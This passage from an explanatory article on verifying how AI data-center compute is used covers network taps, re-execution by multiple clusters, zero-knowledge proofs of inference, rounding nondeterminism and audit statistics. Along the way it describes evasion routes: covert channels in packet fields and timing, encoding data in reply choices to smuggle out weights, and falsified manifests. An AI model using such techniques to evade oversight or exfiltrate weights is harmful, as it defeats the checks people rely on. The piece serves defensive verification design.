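The design is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden training out unnoticed. A tap at the boundary doesn't prevent the training itself. But a secretly trained model is of little use if it can never leave the building or answer a question from outside, and if it does answer, its replies will not match the declared model's. This reasoning holds only if the taps cover every way out. Guards and sensors have to rule out extra cables, hidden radio transmitters and signals sent along the power lines, and the paper leaves that task to others.

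The operator could also hide data in ordinary traffic, for example in packet header numbers that the sender can choose freely or in the length of the gaps between packets. The proposed device overwrites those numbers with random ones and sends packets on a fixed schedule. If one side supplied the random numbers, it could use them to pass messages, so both sides commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

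Nobody has built the complete device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Companies already sell hardware that copies and records traffic at high speeds, for instance to monitor stock exchanges, so speed is probably a smaller problem than securing the device against a determined state.

### One request from capture to re-execution

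Cankaya's working paper combines the taps with a second set of computers that repeat parts of the work. Suppose a group of a few hundred GPUs receives a customer's question, and job 48213 answers it.

The tap records the question and the reply as part of a stream of bytes that also contains file transfers, administrators' login sessions and other customers' requests. It doesn't detect where one message ends and the next begins. It hashes the stream in pieces and sends the hashes to both sides, which store them with their arrival times.

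The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing what each piece is. For example, the operator might list the hashes from a certain interval as covering the reply to a certain request. The operator can write anything in the manifest, just as it can in a job label. The verifier uses the manifest only to find pieces of traffic and to know which claim to test.

Months later, the verifier happens to pick this interval. The operator must then supply the traffic, the matching lines of the manifest, and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the exact weights and software versions. All of this goes into an isolated room in the operator's building. The room contains at least three small clusters, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.

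Each cluster hashes the supplied traffic and compares the hashes with those from the tap. It then reassembles the question and the reply, runs the declared model on the question and checks whether the same reply comes out. Programs can also check the result against rules, such as a list of permitted models. The clusters compare their verdicts, and if they agree, a minimal result leaves the room.

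Repeating the computation requires fast AI chips, which might also be compromised. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small, simple computer give these chips the question and the model but not the reply that the operator claims. A compromised chip then can't copy the claimed reply, so it can pass the check only by doing the computation.

Different failures of the procedure mean different things. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the model gives a different reply, the manifest may be false or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released and both sides investigate.

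Now suppose the 512 GPUs were training a model. The operator might present real conversations that other GPUs had handled and claim that job 48213 produced them. Re-execution alone would not expose this, because the replies did come from the declared model. But the conversations would have crossed the tap around the other GPUs, so their hashes would be recorded there and not at the tap around the 512 GPUs. The smaller the group of machines behind each tap, the more precisely the verifier can link a reply to a job.

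Small groups also help the verifier detect reinforcement learning rollouts, which an operator could truthfully label "inference". If one group generates text and another updates the weights, both the generated text and each new set of weights have to pass through a tap. The verifier could then ask why a chat service kept loading new weights and sending its replies to another cluster. If both parts of the run fit inside one group, none of this traffic crosses the tap, but the group would look busy while sending out too few replies to account for its GPU time.

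Checking permitted training would require larger groups, possibly as large as the whole training cluster, or taps on the much faster links between GPUs. It is still unknown whether cheap splitters work well enough on those links. The working paper is a draft of one researcher's current best idea, published to attract criticism. Nobody has run the complete procedure on a real cluster.

### Proofs of single responses

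Cryptography may eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. In November 2026, Anthropic presented FlashProve, its system for proving that a committed model produced a given response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the private data involved. A customer or verifier can therefore check a response without seeing the weights.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports what this requires for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and can be used for roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs requires about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about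 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

A provider could not afford this for every response, since each GPU that served customers would need about 72 more to prove its work. Random sampling changes the calculation. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, so 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens would take

3,200 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 29,800 seconds,

or a little over eight hours. Larger models would take longer, but an audit of this size would still need only a tiny part of a large cluster.

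According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, FlashProve does not check how the provider chose each token from the model's predictions, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as complete. *Sable*'s system covers both points, but its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to leak a secret model. The system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

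For identifying the type of workload, these gaps matter less than the GPU time that no proof covers, which the operator could spend on training. Song also points out that the proofs in *FlashProve-Next* show that the provider holds a correct record of the computation, but not which GPU did what. An operator could answer customers on 100 GPUs, list the replies under job 48213, and train on the 512 GPUs that the log assigns to that job. The verifier would still need taps or sensors to find out where the replies came from, and an estimate of how much computing they required.

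### Answers that do not match exactly

The result of re-execution is easy to check if the same computation always gives the same result. On GPUs it may not, because they round numbers after each step and can add them in a different order each time. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Differences in a language model are usually far smaller, but one can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply then changes too.

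The verifier could allow for small differences. This would hardly help an operator that wanted to pass off training as inference, since it would still have to present replies from the declared model. But it would help an operator that wanted to smuggle out data, because it could choose between acceptable replies and use the choices as a code. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape in this way. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is

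200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a model of one terabyte in less than three days.

Cankaya thinks the operator can avoid the problem by recording what determines the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the GPUs divide the work, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. Only the last item varies from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number. A program can then reproduce the rounding even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with four billion weights, though the software is not yet efficient. It would make sense to add the chip type and software version to the signed job record, because the operator would then have to state them before the challenge.

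FlashProve avoids rounding differences by proving the computation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Song objects that this is not quite the model customers use, and that the two can diverge on long texts, so an honest provider may be unable to prove a genuine response. *FlashProve-Next* works with the original number formats and checks random parts of the computation within a tolerance. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly computed parts. But at its default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to one-tenth requires 2,073 checks per response instead of 315, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

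### Secrets and storage

The data the verifier wants to check includes model weights worth billions of dollars and customers' private conversations. In Cankaya's design, none of it leaves the operator's building, even in encrypted form. The operator sees everything that leaves the isolated room and can compare it with the output of its own cluster. A malicious device could still leak one bit at a time by choosing whether to cause an error, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of errors. Even a few bits may matter, for example if they reveal whether a certain person used the service.

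Some customers pay for zero data retention, a guarantee that the provider will not keep their data. Dean and Larsen's database would store conversation text only for customers without this guarantee. This is a reasonable concession to privacy, but nobody can repeat the computation without the text, so a dishonest operator could hide training by logging it as work for zero-retention customers. An agreement could require the operator to keep encrypted copies for the length of the audit period, or to prove the computation behind a random sample of these responses before deleting the text.

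The volume of data is large but not prohibitive. Many services send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of packaging. For the cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 80 gigabytes per second,

or about 6.9 million gigabytes a day. The packaging is repetitive, so a program could regenerate it. If the operator stored only the tokens, at four bytes each, it would need about 140,000 gigabytes a day for the replies. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues consider the cost of storage negligible compared with that of a modern data center.

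The rules for lost data matter more than the cost of storage. If the operator can excuse a missing file by blaming a broken disk, it can delete the files that would expose it. Even a 1% allowance for missing data could hide job 48213, which used only 1% of the month's GPU-hours. The operator would have to keep several copies, and the verifier would have to treat missing data like a false record.

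### Faults and cheating

A mismatch may mean that the operator lied, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or that the verifier's software has a bug, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya warns that the checks will no longer deter violations if operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if verifiers treat every bug as a violation.

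Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails the check because of a technical fault. In an audit of 3,200 records, an honest operator would have at least one mismatch about 27% of the time. The verifier could ignore the first few mismatches, but then it would miss more cheating unless it also checked more records. The table compares how three rules perform when an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records.

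| Records checked | Mismatches needed for an accusation | Honest operator accused | Cheating operator accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 27% | 97% |
| 3,200 | 3 | 0.4% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.4% | 98% |

These figures assume that faults occur at random. A faulty software update could cause hundreds of mismatches in a day, so the two sides would first have to run the system under supervision for a while to learn which faults occur and how often. Cankaya also recommends that they agree in advance on steps for the operator to disclose progressively more until the cause of a mismatch is clear.

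The signed log also helps at this stage. If four of five mismatches fall within job 48213, which used 1% of the GPU-hours, random faults are an unlikely cause. The verifier can draw another 1,000 samples from that job alone. If a broken machine caused the mismatches, new ones should cluster on that machine and the rest of the job should pass. If the whole job was training, the operator will need to produce conversations for hundreds of other moments in those six days, and it committed to its account of all of them before the first challenge.
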